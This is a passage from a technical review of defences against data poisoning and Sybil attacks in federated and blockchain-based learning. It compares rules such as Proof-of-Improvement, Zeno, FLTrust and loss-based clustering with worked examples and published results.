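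No single amount of noise defeated every rule. With ten Sybils and no noise, Krum chose one of the identical hostile updates, while FoolsGold ignored them all. With a little noise, both rules withstood the attack, but the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score. An attacker who knows which rule a public system uses can tailor the noise to that rule.

### Checking who sends the updates

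Hospitals, unlike anonymous accounts, have licences that an authority can check. Tertulino and colleagues therefore had a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, give each real hospital a credential tied to its blockchain address. In every round, each hospital sends its update to the server and records the update's digital fingerprint through a smart contract. The contract rejects fingerprints from addresses without a valid credential, and the server combines only updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

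The contract rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training. With 15 label-flipping Sybils, or 60% of all would-be participants, the AUC was 0.869, within the normal variation between runs. This result follows from the design, because the server discards every update that has no accepted fingerprint, whatever the update contains. The protection depends on an honest issuer with a secure signing key and on a server that follows the rules. If the issuer gave credentials to invented hospitals, Sybils could submit accepted updates.

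If all the hospitals trust whoever runs the server, ordinary digital certificates would keep Sybils out at almost no cost, without the blockchain. A blockchain adds a public record of who took part, which any member can audit. At the prices that Tertulino and colleagues assumed, recording a round with ten hospitals costs about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of it.

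Reputation is another way to decide whom to trust, and it doesn't need an issuer. But new honest participants start with no reputation, and an attacker can behave well for months to earn trust and then misuse it.

A credential shows who sent an update, but not whether the update is honest. When the largest credentialed hospital flipped its labels, the identity check followed by plain averaging gave AUCs of 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 in three runs. When the two largest did so, the AUCs were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Plain averaging weights each hospital by its number of records, so the largest hospitals have the most influence.

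Replacing the average with a median solved this problem in the tests. After the identity check, the median kept the AUC at 0.894 with one dishonest hospital and 0.893 with two. The AUC was also 0.893 when five, ten or 15 Sybils tried to submit identical random updates. Without the check, ten Sybils reduced the median's AUC to 0.500. The median needs an honest majority, which the check preserves by removing the Sybils.

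Tertulino and colleagues never tested Sybils and dishonest hospitals together, although the check should exclude the Sybils either way. More importantly, they tried at most two dishonest hospitals out of ten. The median becomes unreliable once five are dishonest, and Allouah and colleagues' result suggests that it could fail with fewer when honest hospitals treat very different patients.

The fraud detector can't easily copy this arrangement. No authority licenses everyone who might report a theft, and requiring credentials would shut out the anonymous contributors an open system is meant to attract. The detector also takes one transaction at a time, so it has no round of updates to take a median of. It needs trusted examples to judge each update separately.

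## How does an accept-or-reject rule decide?

Accept-or-reject rules differ mainly in what they measure on the trusted examples and how much harm they allow. Both choices affect how many poisoned updates the rule accepts and how many honest ones it rejects.

### Reject On Negative Impact

An early rule of this kind protected a spam filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its members receive, so anyone who can email the organisation can add to the training data.

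SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in this case. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, and every word in them becomes more suspicious. Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 dictionary emails, its score is 0.91.

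Those 101 emails make up about 1% of the training messages. At that level, a version of the attack that used 90,000 words common in online newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence because the attack emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each new message affects a small copy of the filter. It draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the initial pool of mail. It trains one copy on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this for five separate draws and rejects the message if the average harm is large. One message's effect is visible in such a small training set but could be too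 slight to measure among 10,000 messages.

Nelson and colleagues tried the rule on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those two numbers separates the groups perfectly, but the test was small and they called it preliminary. The results also suggest that a rule with no tolerance for harm would have rejected some ordinary spam that belonged in the training data. The defence failed against focused attacks, which poison the words expected in one particular future email, because the damage may not appear in mail already collected.

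### Proof-of-Improvement

Proof-of-Improvement, the fraud detector's rule, tests each update on the live model and tolerates no measured harm. Alhaidari and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. A participant submits one transaction, labelled as an attack or as normal, together with a deposit.
2. A smart contract trains the current model on that transaction, which produces a candidate with slightly different parameters.
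3. The contract runs the candidate on the whole validation set and computes its accuracy, precision, recall and F1.
4. If at least one score is higher than the current model's and none is lower, the candidate becomes the new public model. Otherwise the contract discards it.
5. The blockchain keeps a permanent record of the decision and the scores, so anyone can check them.

Suppose the validation set holds 50 attacks and 50 normal transactions. The current model catches 40 attacks, misses 10, wrongly flags 10 normal transactions and passes the other 40. All four scores are then 80%. The table shows what happens to several possible updates.

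| Effect of the update | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more attack caught | 81% | 80.4% | 82% | 81.2% | Accept |
| One more attack caught, one more false alarm | 80% | 78.8% | 82% | 80.4% | Reject |
| Four more attacks caught, one more false alarm | 83% | 80% | 88% | 83.8% | Accept |
| One more attack missed, all ten false alarms gone | 89% | 100% | 78% | 87.6% | Reject |

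In the second row, the model catches 41 attacks but flags 52 transactions, so precision drops from 40/50 to 41/52. An update that adds false alarms avoids lowering precision only if it adds correct detections in at least the current ratio, which here is four for each false alarm. If the model already caught 48 attacks with two false alarms, the ratio would be 24 to one and only two attacks would remain to be caught, so no update that added a false alarm could pass.

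Accuracy and F1 add nothing to the rule as long as at least half of the flagged transactions are attacks, because any update that lowers neither precision nor recall then lowers neither of them. In effect, the rule requires only that precision and recall not fall, and it treats the two equally however much money is at stake. The 298 thefts in Alhaidari and colleagues' collection cost about $12.5 million each on average, so a platform might accept blocking one more customer to stop one more theft, but the rule would reject an update that did this.

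Alhaidari and colleagues usually require an improvement, but in one passage they accept an update that "maintains or improves" at least one score without lowering the others. Taken literally, this would admit updates that leave every score unchanged. Training on a single transaction often produces such an update, because it shifts probabilities a little without changing any decision on the validation set. Requiring an improvement rejects all of these updates, including helpful ones, but accepting them would let an attacker send a long series and move the parameters considerably before any score fell.

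A separate limit controls the mix of classes. If normal transactions outnumber attacks by a large factor, such as five to one, the contract refuses further normal examples until more attacks arrive. This prevents a flood of normal transactions from teaching the model to flag nothing. However, participants supply the labels, and the limit counts them without checking that they are true.

### Measuring loss instead of counting mistakes

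All four Proof-of-Improvement scores are calculated by counting decisions, so they don't reflect improvements too small to move a probability across the cut-off. Suppose the model gives a theft in the validation set a probability of 0.30, and an update raises this to 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model still misses the theft and the scores stay the same, even though the loss on that theft, −ln p, falls from 1.20 to 0.80.

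*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes a rule for federated learning that uses loss. For each participant, the server combines everyone's updates into a model A, then leaves that participant out and combines the rest into a model B. It measures both on a validation set and computes

loss impact = L(A) − L(B).

A positive number means that including the participant made the model worse. The server removes the c participants with the largest impact, where c is an upper limit on the number of hostile ones, and combines the others. It always removes c participants, even if everyone is honest.

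The same study compared this rule with a version that uses the error rate. In the test, 100 participants, 20 of them hostile, trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and the server had 100 validation images. When the server used a trimmed mean, an attack designed against that method raised the error from 12% to 23%. Removing participants by loss brought the error back to 12%, but removing them by error rate reduced it only to 21%. A likely reason is that the error rate on 100 images changes only in whole percentage points, so many participants tie on error rate but can still be ranked by loss.

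Loss-based rejection worked much less well with Krum, the rule that keeps a single update. An attack designed against Krum raised the error from 14% to 72%, and loss-based rejection reduced it only to 58%. Leaving out one participant at a time may do little to detect attackers who cooperate. If Krum has chosen a hostile update and that update is removed, Krum may just choose a near copy from another attacker, so the loss hardly changes.

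Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, avoid this problem by scoring every update on its own. For current parameters θ, learning rate η and a proposed gradient u, the score is

score(u) = L(θ) − L(θ − ηu) − ρ‖u‖².

The first two terms give the fall in loss on the trusted examples. The last term penalises large updates, because a small update does less damage if it turns out to be harmful. In this term, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of the update's entries and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an update reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.46, and ρ is 0.0005. If ‖u‖² is 20, the penalty is 0.01 and the score is 0.03. If ‖u‖² is 100, the penalty is 0.05 and the score is −0.01.

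Zeno then ranks the m updates in a round and averages the m − b with the highest scores. The number removed, b, must be at least the number of hostile updates, but honest updates can be a minority. The server draws its trusted examples (only four per round in the main tests) after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor an update to the exact examples used to score it. The fraud detector lacks this protection because its whole validation set is public.

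Ranking is useless when updates arrive one at a time, because there is nothing to rank them against. In a follow-up, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replaced it with a fixed threshold. Their basic version, Zeno+, first rescales each update to the length of the gradient computed on trusted examples. It then accepts the update if

score(u) ≥ −ηε,

where ε sets the tolerance. In their experiments η and ε were both 0.1, so the threshold was −0.01, and ρ was 0.002. With those settings, an update for which ‖u‖² is 1 may raise the loss by up to 0.008 and still pass. At a ‖u‖² of 5 the penalty uses up the whole tolerance, so the loss may not rise at all, and longer updates have to reduce it.

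### Comparing directions

Calculating the loss after every proposed update is expensive, so Zeno++ estimates the change instead. It multiplies the update by v, the gradient on the trusted examples, entry by entry and adds up the products. This inner product is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. Since Zeno++ also gives them the same length, its test simplifies to

cos(u, v) ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖².

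The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With Xie and colleagues' settings, the required cosine is about 0.02 when the trusted gradient v is very long and 0 when ‖v‖² is 5. Once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.1, even an update in the opposite direction to v passes. Such an update is short and can do only slight harm, but an attacker could send many of them.

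FLTrust uses the cosine to decide how much influence each update gets. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, for example 100 examples, and train on it each round just as a participant would. This gives a trusted update g₀. Each participant's update gᵢ then receives a weight

wᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

and the server stretches or shrinks gᵢ to the length of g₀. The combined update is the weighted average of the rescaled updates:

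g = Σ wᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the trusted update is (1, 0). Three participants send updates:

| Participant's update | Cosine with the trusted update | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (6, −8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−30, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

A plain average would be (−7.7, −2.5), which moves the model far in the wrong direction. FLTrust drops the third update, cuts the second to a tenth of its length and produces (0.71, 0). It doesn't require a count of the hostile participants. Cao and colleagues leave the trusted update out of the average because it comes from very little data, and including it with a full weight of 1 could reduce the contribution of honest participants.

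A positive cosine still leaves an attacker some freedom. If the second update had arrived alone, its weight would have cancelled out of the formula and the model would have moved by (0.6, −0.8), further sideways than forwards. With one update at a time, as in the fraud detector, FLTrust therefore becomes an accept-or-reject rule that keeps any update with a positive cosine. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against attacks they designed to exploit the formula.

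### Deciding without a server

The federated rules above rely on a trusted server to hold the clean data and do the checking. In a network without one, each participant can check its neighbours' models on its own data. *Sentinel*, a defence by Chao Feng and colleagues, does this in three steps. A participant first discards any neighbour's model whose average cosine similarity to its own falls below a threshold. It then measures each remaining model's loss on a sample of its own validation data, with at least 300 examples recommended. It averages that loss with the neighbour's losses from earlier rounds and gives less weight to neighbours whose average is much higher than its own. Finally, it limits the size of the remaining models, using its own as a guide, and averages them using these weights.

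This removes the need for a central authority, but each participant judges the others by its own data. A children's hospital could reject an honest model from a hospital that mostly treats elderly patients because the model predicts poorly for children. Feng and colleagues found that *Sentinel* did well when participants had similar data and worse when their data differed, as did the other robust methods they tried.

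In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report the same weakness in defences that rely on trusted data held by a server. Their alternative gives every participant the same small set of examples to train on alongside its private data. The server then checks how confidently each returned model classifies those shared examples, since poisoning tends to reduce that confidence. To learn which differences in confidence are suspicious, the server trains practice models in advance, some honestly and some with known attacks. Because every participant has trained on the shared examples, an honest one with unusual private data should still do well on them. But an attacker might also do well by training properly on the shared examples and confining the poison to other inputs.

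### What strict checking costs

A rule can stop every attack by rejecting almost everything. Xie and colleagues tested Kardam, an earlier filter for updates that arrive one at a time, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It blocked all the hostile updates but also about 99% of the honest ones, and the resulting model was worse than one trained only on the server's 2,500 validation images. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates and still produced a much better model than training on the validation images alone. Rejecting half may be acceptable when honest updates are plentiful and similar, since the accepted updates can replace the rejected ones. It is more serious when each update contains rare information, such as the first report of a new kind of theft.

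New information is also especially likely to fail the test. If the validation set has no example of the new theft, learning to recognise it raises none of the four scores, and Proof-of-Improvement rejects the report. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks* warns that its rules make a model slower to adapt, because new data can look malicious. Alhaidari and colleagues let participants vote to add examples to the validation set, so the fraud detector may not be able to learn about a new threat until they have voted.

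The order of updates also affects which ones the rule accepts. Suppose the model with 40 correct detections and 10 false alarms receives two honest updates whose effects add up. Update X catches four more attacks and adds one false alarm, while update Y removes five false alarms. If X comes first, both pass, and the model ends with 44 correct detections and six false alarms. If Y comes first, precision rises to 40/45, or 88.9%. X would then lower it to 44/50, or 88%, so the rule rejects X and the model still misses ten attacks. An attacker who can influence the order may therefore be able to keep a useful update out.

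A model can also get stuck at a local optimum, where no single update passes although a better model exists. Suppose the model again starts with 40 correct detections and 10 false alarms. One update would catch three more attacks but add a false alarm, and another would remove six false alarms but miss one more attack. The rule rejects both, because the first lowers precision and the second lowers recall. Together they would give 42 correct detections and five false alarms, which is better on all four scores. Testing updates in groups would solve this case, but it could also let a harmful update pass alongside a very good one.

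Alhaidari and colleagues suggest simulated annealing as a possible remedy. This search method occasionally accepts a slightly worse result to reach a better one later. Zeno+'s tolerance can have a similar effect, but in an open system an attacker can exploit it repeatedly. If a rule lets each update lower accuracy by half a percentage point relative to the current model, 20 updates could lower it by ten points. If the rule instead compared each candidate with the best earlier version, the total loss on the validation set would be at most half a point, though the model could still get stuck.

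Finally, each check takes computation. Proof-of-Improvement runs every candidate on the whole validation set, so Alhaidari and colleagues keep that set small and do the work on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. They measured an earlier system, ML2SC, which used 2.0 to 2.4 million gas (Ethereum's unit of computation) to classify 50 stored examples. At that rate, testing one update on 500 examples would take 20 to 24 million gas, most of the roughly 30 million they give as the limit for an entire Ethereum block.

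The federated rules vary widely in how much computation they need. With 100 participants and 100 validation images, loss-based rejection evaluates 101 combined models each round, or 10,100 classifications. In Xie and colleagues' tests of Zeno, the server evaluated 21 models on four examples each, or 84 classifications, which was less work than a single participant did on its own batch of 100. Zeno++ reused each trusted gradient for up to ten updates and computed an average of 12.8 example gradients per update. FLTrust's server trains once per round, however many participants there are, and then quickly compares each update's direction with that of its own update.

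## How well have these rules held up under heavy contamination?

In published tests, rules that use trusted data have kept image classifiers close to their normal accuracy when half of the participants were hostile, and in one study when 90% were. The evidence for Proof-of-Improvement is weaker, because its only poisoning experiment tests the fraud detector on the same transactions that the rule used to choose updates.

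### The Proof-of-Improvement stress test

Alhaidari and colleagues started each model from 50 real transactions, drawn at random from both attacks and normal transactions. They then trained it on one transaction at a time, adding malicious or fabricated updates equal in size to 50% of the training data. Each malicious update had either a flipped label or noisy features. In one version, Proof-of-Improvement checked every update on the full test set and kept only those that passed. In the other, every update changed the model. The models included logistic regression and an SVM.

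The results appear only as curves that track the scores as updates arrive, with green lines marking accepted updates and red lines marking rejected ones. The filtered models' scores were steadier on all the measures, while logistic regression and the SVM deteriorated severely without the filter. Linear models may be especially exposed because they use the same few parameters for every decision, so one flipped label can affect how every transaction is classified. In the larger networks, updates typically change only the output layer.

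Alhaidari and colleagues give no final scores for this experiment and don't state how many updates the stream contained or how many honest and malicious updates the rule accepted. The graphs cover flips and noise together, so they don't show which attack was harder to stop. The size of the noise is also unknown.

### Reading the curves

Steady scores are weak evidence, because a rule that rejected every update would keep them perfectly level. The green lines show that Proof-of-Improvement accepted some updates, but it matters more how far those updates raised the scores above the starting model's. If the gain was small, a platform could have ignored everyone's contributions and trained only on the 50 transactions.

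The rule also used information that a working fraud detector would lack. Alhaidari and colleagues split their data by date, with earlier transactions in the training set and later ones (376 normal transactions and 96 attacks) in the test set. This split is a good test of whether a finished model recognises new thefts. In the stress test, however, the rule apparently used those later thefts to judge each update, which a real platform couldn't do because they wouldn't have happened yet.

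The experiments also lack a run without poison. Training on one example at a time can be erratic even when every label is correct, so some of the linear models' deterioration might have happened anyway. Training on only the honest updates, without a filter, would show how much of it the poison caused.

The uncertainty over the contamination rate matters more for the comparison with unfiltered training than for Proof-of-Improvement itself. The rule tests each update on the same validation set regardless of what other participants send, so a given flip gets the same test whether the rate is one third or one half. Unfiltered training is much more sensitive to the rate. Random flips at a rate of one half would leave it nothing to learn from, so beating it at that rate would be less impressive than it sounds.

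The attackers apparently didn't adapt to the rule either. Alhaidari and colleagues describe plain flips and noise, and leave sophisticated strategies to future work. Because the validation set is public, attackers could test their updates privately and submit only those that pass. The rule would then accept everything they submitted, at any contamination rate.

An independent test set would make the result much easier to interpret. The rule would choose updates using earlier thefts, and the researchers would measure recall on later thefts that the rule had never used. Suppose the starting model caught 70% of the later thefts, a model trained only on the honest updates caught 90%, and the filtered model caught 85%. The filter would have preserved three quarters of the improvement from honest updates. If the filtered model caught only 71%, the filter would have protected the model mainly by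 preventing it from learning.

### Grouping participants by loss

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) had the server use some trusted images to judge participants and others only to measure accuracy. Ten participants, five of them hostile, trained on images divided at random, so everyone had similar data. For judging, the server had about 4,000 images in the experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 5,000 in those on CIFAR-10. That is a lot of trusted data, since each participant had only 5,000 or 6,000 images.

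In each round, the server uses its trusted images to compute the loss of each of the ten participants' models, then sorts the losses into two groups. It starts with the lowest and highest losses as the centres of the groups and assigns every other loss to the nearer centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, reassigns the losses, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The server averages the models in the low-loss group to make the new shared model. The method doesn't require knowing how many participants are hostile.

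The attack began in round 15 of 50. Hostile participants reversed the order of the labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. The table gives average accuracy after the attack began, over three runs. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of keeping one.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss grouping, no attack | 98.5% | 88.9% | 67.0% |
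| Loss grouping | 98.4% | 88.7% | 64.9% |
| Plain averaging | 36.7% | 38.2% | 31.8% |
| Median | 41.3% | 35.8% | 33.2% |
| Krum | 48.7% | 43.2% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 49.8% | 43.1% | 65.1% |

Krum's result on MNIST is close to what it would get by choosing at random between the honest and hostile groups. The reversed labels are wrong for every digit, so a rule that followed each group in half the rounds would average about 49% accuracy. Kritharakis and colleagues saw Krum's accuracy swing sharply from round to round, which fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum did as well as loss grouping, presumably because the honest updates there were closer together than the hostile ones.

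Kritharakis and colleagues also sketch why the server can tolerate a hostile majority. In a simplified version, the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data, so the chosen model does at least as well on that data as any honest model. If the loss on the trusted data never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss can exceed the honest models' average true loss by at most 2δ. This bound holds for any number of attackers, as long as at least one participant is honest.

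The tested version averages a whole group, so attackers who cooperate can exploit it. If five honest models have a loss of 0.2, four hostile ones have a loss of 0.9, and a fifth hostile one has a loss of 50, the first centres are 0.2 and 50. The four models at 0.9 then join the honest group and stay there when the centres move, so only the fifth hostile model is excluded from the average. The experiments don't cover this attack because the attackers in them act independently.

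The late start may also have made the attack easier to detect. By round 15 the shared model had learned a good deal, so a model trained on reversed labels would have had an unusually high loss. Hostile models may stand out less in the first few rounds, when every model's loss is high, and an open system has to expect attacks in those rounds too.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* combines the server's own training on trusted data with a filter that removes updates that do not lower the server's loss. The paper argues that the server's gradient roughly follows the overall gradient while the model is far from its best. As the model improves, the trusted data may therefore become a less reliable guide.

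### When 90% of participants are hostile

Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with up to 27 of 30 participants hostile. FedGuard checks for unusual confidence on a few examples that everyone trains on. The trusted set was 0.01% of each dataset, copied 100 times. That is about seven different images for MNIST, too few to include every digit, and about five for GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

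Seven kinds of attack ran in every round. Some participants corrupted half of their training data, for instance by flipping labels, while others reversed the sign of their updates or sent random parameters. The table compares FedGuard's accuracy under attack with that of plain averaging when all participants were honest.

| Dataset | Similar data: FedGuard | Similar data: no attack | Very different data: FedGuard | Very different data: no attack |
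|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 90.0% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Traffic signs | 97.8% | 99.9% | 87.3% | 99.2% |

With similar data on MNIST, FLTrust reached only 26.2% accuracy, and loss-based rejection reached 9.7%, which is no better than guessing. However, both used the same tiny trusted set, smaller than the roughly 100 examples FLTrust's designers suggested. On the traffic signs, loss-based rejection matched FedGuard at 97.8%, so it doesn't fail on every dataset.

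The 27 hostile participants were also split across seven attacks, so there were about four per attack, compared with three honest participants. Some of the attacks do little to lower accuracy. One adds slight noise to a properly trained model, and another plants a hidden trigger that doesn't affect ordinary images. Even the median, which has no guarantee once half the participants are hostile, reached 75.7% accuracy on MNIST. Twenty-seven participants who all swapped labels in the same way would be a harder test. The experiments also don't include any attack designed to evade FedGuard's detector.

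The results for data that differ greatly between participants are hard to explain. Under the setting Jiang and colleagues report, most examples of each digit usually go to a single participant. Three honest participants out of 30 would therefore hold about a tenth of the data on average, or roughly one digit's worth. Yet an accuracy of 92.9% requires a model to recognise all ten digits at least some of the time. In a more extreme test, with one honest participant out of eight, FedGuard never accepted a hostile model in ten rounds and reached 84.8%, which requires at least nine digits. It is unlikely to have learned the digits that participant lacked from seven trusted images. The data may have been divided more evenly than the setting implies.

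### Trusted data against a hostile minority

Trusted data can help even when most participants are honest. In *FedReason* (2026), a large language model decides how much weight each participant's update gets, using a small set of trusted examples on the server. In its test, three of ten participants flipped their labels. Plain averaging reached 78.9% accuracy, the median and trimmed mean between 71% and 72%, and Krum 52.7%. The two methods with trusted examples did best, with 86.2% for FLTrust and 84.9% for *FedReason*. Without an attack, each reached about 87.8%.

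*FedReason* also found label flipping harder to detect than sign reversal. It excluded all three sign-reversing participants from the first round without excluding any honest ones. A reversed update has the wrong sign in every parameter, whereas a participant with flipped labels still trains normally.

Methods without trusted data have to rely on agreement among participants. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) has the server learn during training how much weight to give each participant. The server takes a trial step, asks participants for their losses and gradients at the new point, and shifts weight towards those whose updates help reduce the weighted loss. Because a hostile participant can report any loss, the server limits each participant's weight and gives some participants none. Parsa and colleagues show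 the method working on MNIST with 40% of participants hostile, which still leaves an honest majority.

### Rejecting only the unusually harmful updates

Most of these results don't show how many honest updates a defence discards. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) measured this directly, though with a much smaller hostile share. Ten of the 50 participants labelled every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. In each of 100 rounds, ten randomly chosen participants trained on their own MNIST images. A coordinator judged the updates on 1,000 trusted images, and the result was measured on a separate test set.

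Their rule allows an update to do some harm, because an honest participant with unusual data can temporarily make the model worse on the trusted images. It compares each update with the others in the round. If g is the change in accuracy that an update causes on the trusted images, and m is the median of these changes, the score is

z = (g − m) / s, where s = 1.4826 × the median of |g − m|.

The rule rejects an update if z is below −3.5. Suppose eight honest updates change accuracy by 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.9 percentage points, while two hostile ones change it by −12 and −15. The median is −0.4 and s is about 0.67, so the rule rejects any update that lowers accuracy by more than about 2.7 points. It therefore accepts all the honest updates and rejects both hostile ones. A rule that allowed no fall in accuracy would have rejected five of the honest updates.

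A second check compares each update's direction and length with the round's typical update. An update of ordinary length passes only if its cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median is at least 0.1. The coordinator then combines the accepted updates with a trimmed mean, weighted by a trust score based on each participant's current and past behaviour.

| | Moderately varied data | Highly varied data |
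|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates accepted | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Honest updates accepted | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy with screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy with trust weights only | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy with trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% |

Screening therefore wasn't needed for high accuracy. Trust weights alone did as well or better, although they let every malicious update in. With moderately varied data, honest participants' trust settled near 0.48 under the screening method, while attackers' trust fell to about 0.03. At these scores, two attackers among ten would have only 1.5% of the total weight. Shrestha and Joshi argue that rejection matters more when acceptance earns a reward, as it does for the fraud detector.

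The trimmed mean was a weak baseline in this comparison because it discarded only one value at each end, although an average round included two attackers. The final accuracy of plain averaging also depended heavily on chance, with a standard deviation of 33 points across the five runs on moderately varied data. Averaged over all of training, accuracy was 80.7% with plain averaging and 94.1% with screening.

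Shrestha and Joshi don't know which honest participants had their updates rejected. If those participants mostly had rare data, the model would lose more than the 23% rejection rate suggests. *PoCQ* addresses the related risk of banning honest participants for being unusual. It suspends participants for a limited time when the evidence against them is only statistical, and removes them permanently only when the public record proves they broke the rules.

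Higher contamination would strain even good acceptance rates. The table below applies the measured rates to larger hostile shares.

| Hostile share of submitted updates | Hostile share of accepted updates, moderately varied data | Hostile share of accepted updates, highly varied data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 90% | 29% | 57% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because the rule relies on the round's median. If six of ten updates were equally harmful, the median would be harmful too, and all six would pass the accuracy check. With ten of the 50 participants attacking, attackers make up at least half of a randomly selected round only about twice in 100 rounds, so the experiment hardly tested this case.

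### Comparing the results

The table uses MNIST results for the three image studies, since all three include that dataset.

| Study | Hostile share | Trusted data for judging updates | Accuracy under attack (without attack) | Honest updates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhaidari and colleagues | One third to one half of updates | 472 transactions, plus 50 to start the model | Curves only | Not reported |
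| Kritharakis and colleagues | 50% of participants, from round 15 | About 4,000 images | 98.4% (98.5%) | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues, similar data | 90% of participants | About 7 images | 96.2% (98.6%) | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues, very different data | 90% of participants | About 7 images | 92.9% (97.3%) | Not reported |
| Shrestha and Joshi, moderately varied data | 20% of participants | 1,000 images | 98.4% (98.5%) | 9.7% |
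| Shrestha and Joshi, highly varied data | 20% of participants | 1,000 images | 95.3% (not tested) | 23.1% |

The table can't be used to rank the rules because the studies' methods differ. Kritharakis and colleagues average accuracy over all the rounds after the attack begins, while Shrestha and Joshi report it at the end. The studies also flip labels differently, and Jiang and colleagues mix label flips with six other attacks. The researchers chose the sizes of their trusted sets, so the table doesn't show the minimum size that any rule needs.

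The fraud detector is further removed from all of these studies. It evaluates one transaction at a time, with no other updates in the round for comparison, whereas the rules in the image studies evaluate updates that each summarise training on many examples. The task is also harder. A good digit classifier is right about 98% of the time, so flipped labels clearly contradict its predictions. The best F1 among the fully trained fraud detectors was 82%, so some honest transactions will contradict the model's predictions too.

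## How small can the trusted data be, and how long can it be reused?

Fifty trusted examples can be enough to start a shared model, but they are too few to judge updates reliably. Judging one small update takes several hundred examples. Judging a long series of updates with the same examples can take thousands, because participants learn a little about the examples from each decision.

### Starting from a weak model

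The bootstrap set only has to provide a starting point, so it can help a server recognise good updates even when it is too small to train an accurate model by itself. When Cao and colleagues trained a digit classifier on only the 100 trusted images held by FLTrust's server, it misread 21% of the test digits. When the server used those images to weigh updates from 100 participants, the error fell to 5%.

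A weak first model makes the acceptance rule easier to satisfy. Under Proof-of-Improvement, an update needs four new correct detections to offset each new false alarm when precision is 80%, but only 1.5 when precision is 60%. A weak model also makes many common mistakes, so an attacker can submit an update that corrects some of them while damaging the model on rare cases missing from the validation set. The rule then compares every later update with the damaged model.

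This early phase may be short if honest data arrive quickly. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead, starting with 40 intensive-care admissions and retraining it as new ones arrived. The model improved rapidly at first and then more slowly.

A platform with few trusted examples should probably keep most of them for validation, because honest updates can improve a weak initial model but no update can fix an unreliable validation test.

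### How noisy is one decision?

A model's accuracy on a validation set differs by chance from its true accuracy, which is its accuracy on all the cases it will handle. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true accuracy p and n randomly chosen examples. The table shows the standard error for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Validation examples | Standard error, in percentage points | Range that contains about 95% of results |
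|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 69% to 91% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 78.9% to 81.1% |

Recall is noisier than accuracy because it is measured only on the attacks. If the true recall is 90%, the estimate from the 96 attacks in the fraud detector's stress test has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

An acceptance rule has an easier task than measuring a single model, because it compares two nearly identical models on the same examples. Most of the sampling error cancels, and only the decisions that change matter. Suppose an update corrects a share f of the current model's decisions and spoils a share b, and a strict rule accepts it only if it fixes at least one error on the validation set and adds none. The chance of passing is the chance of no new errors minus the chance of no changes at all:

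(1 − b)ⁿ − (1 − b − f)ⁿ.

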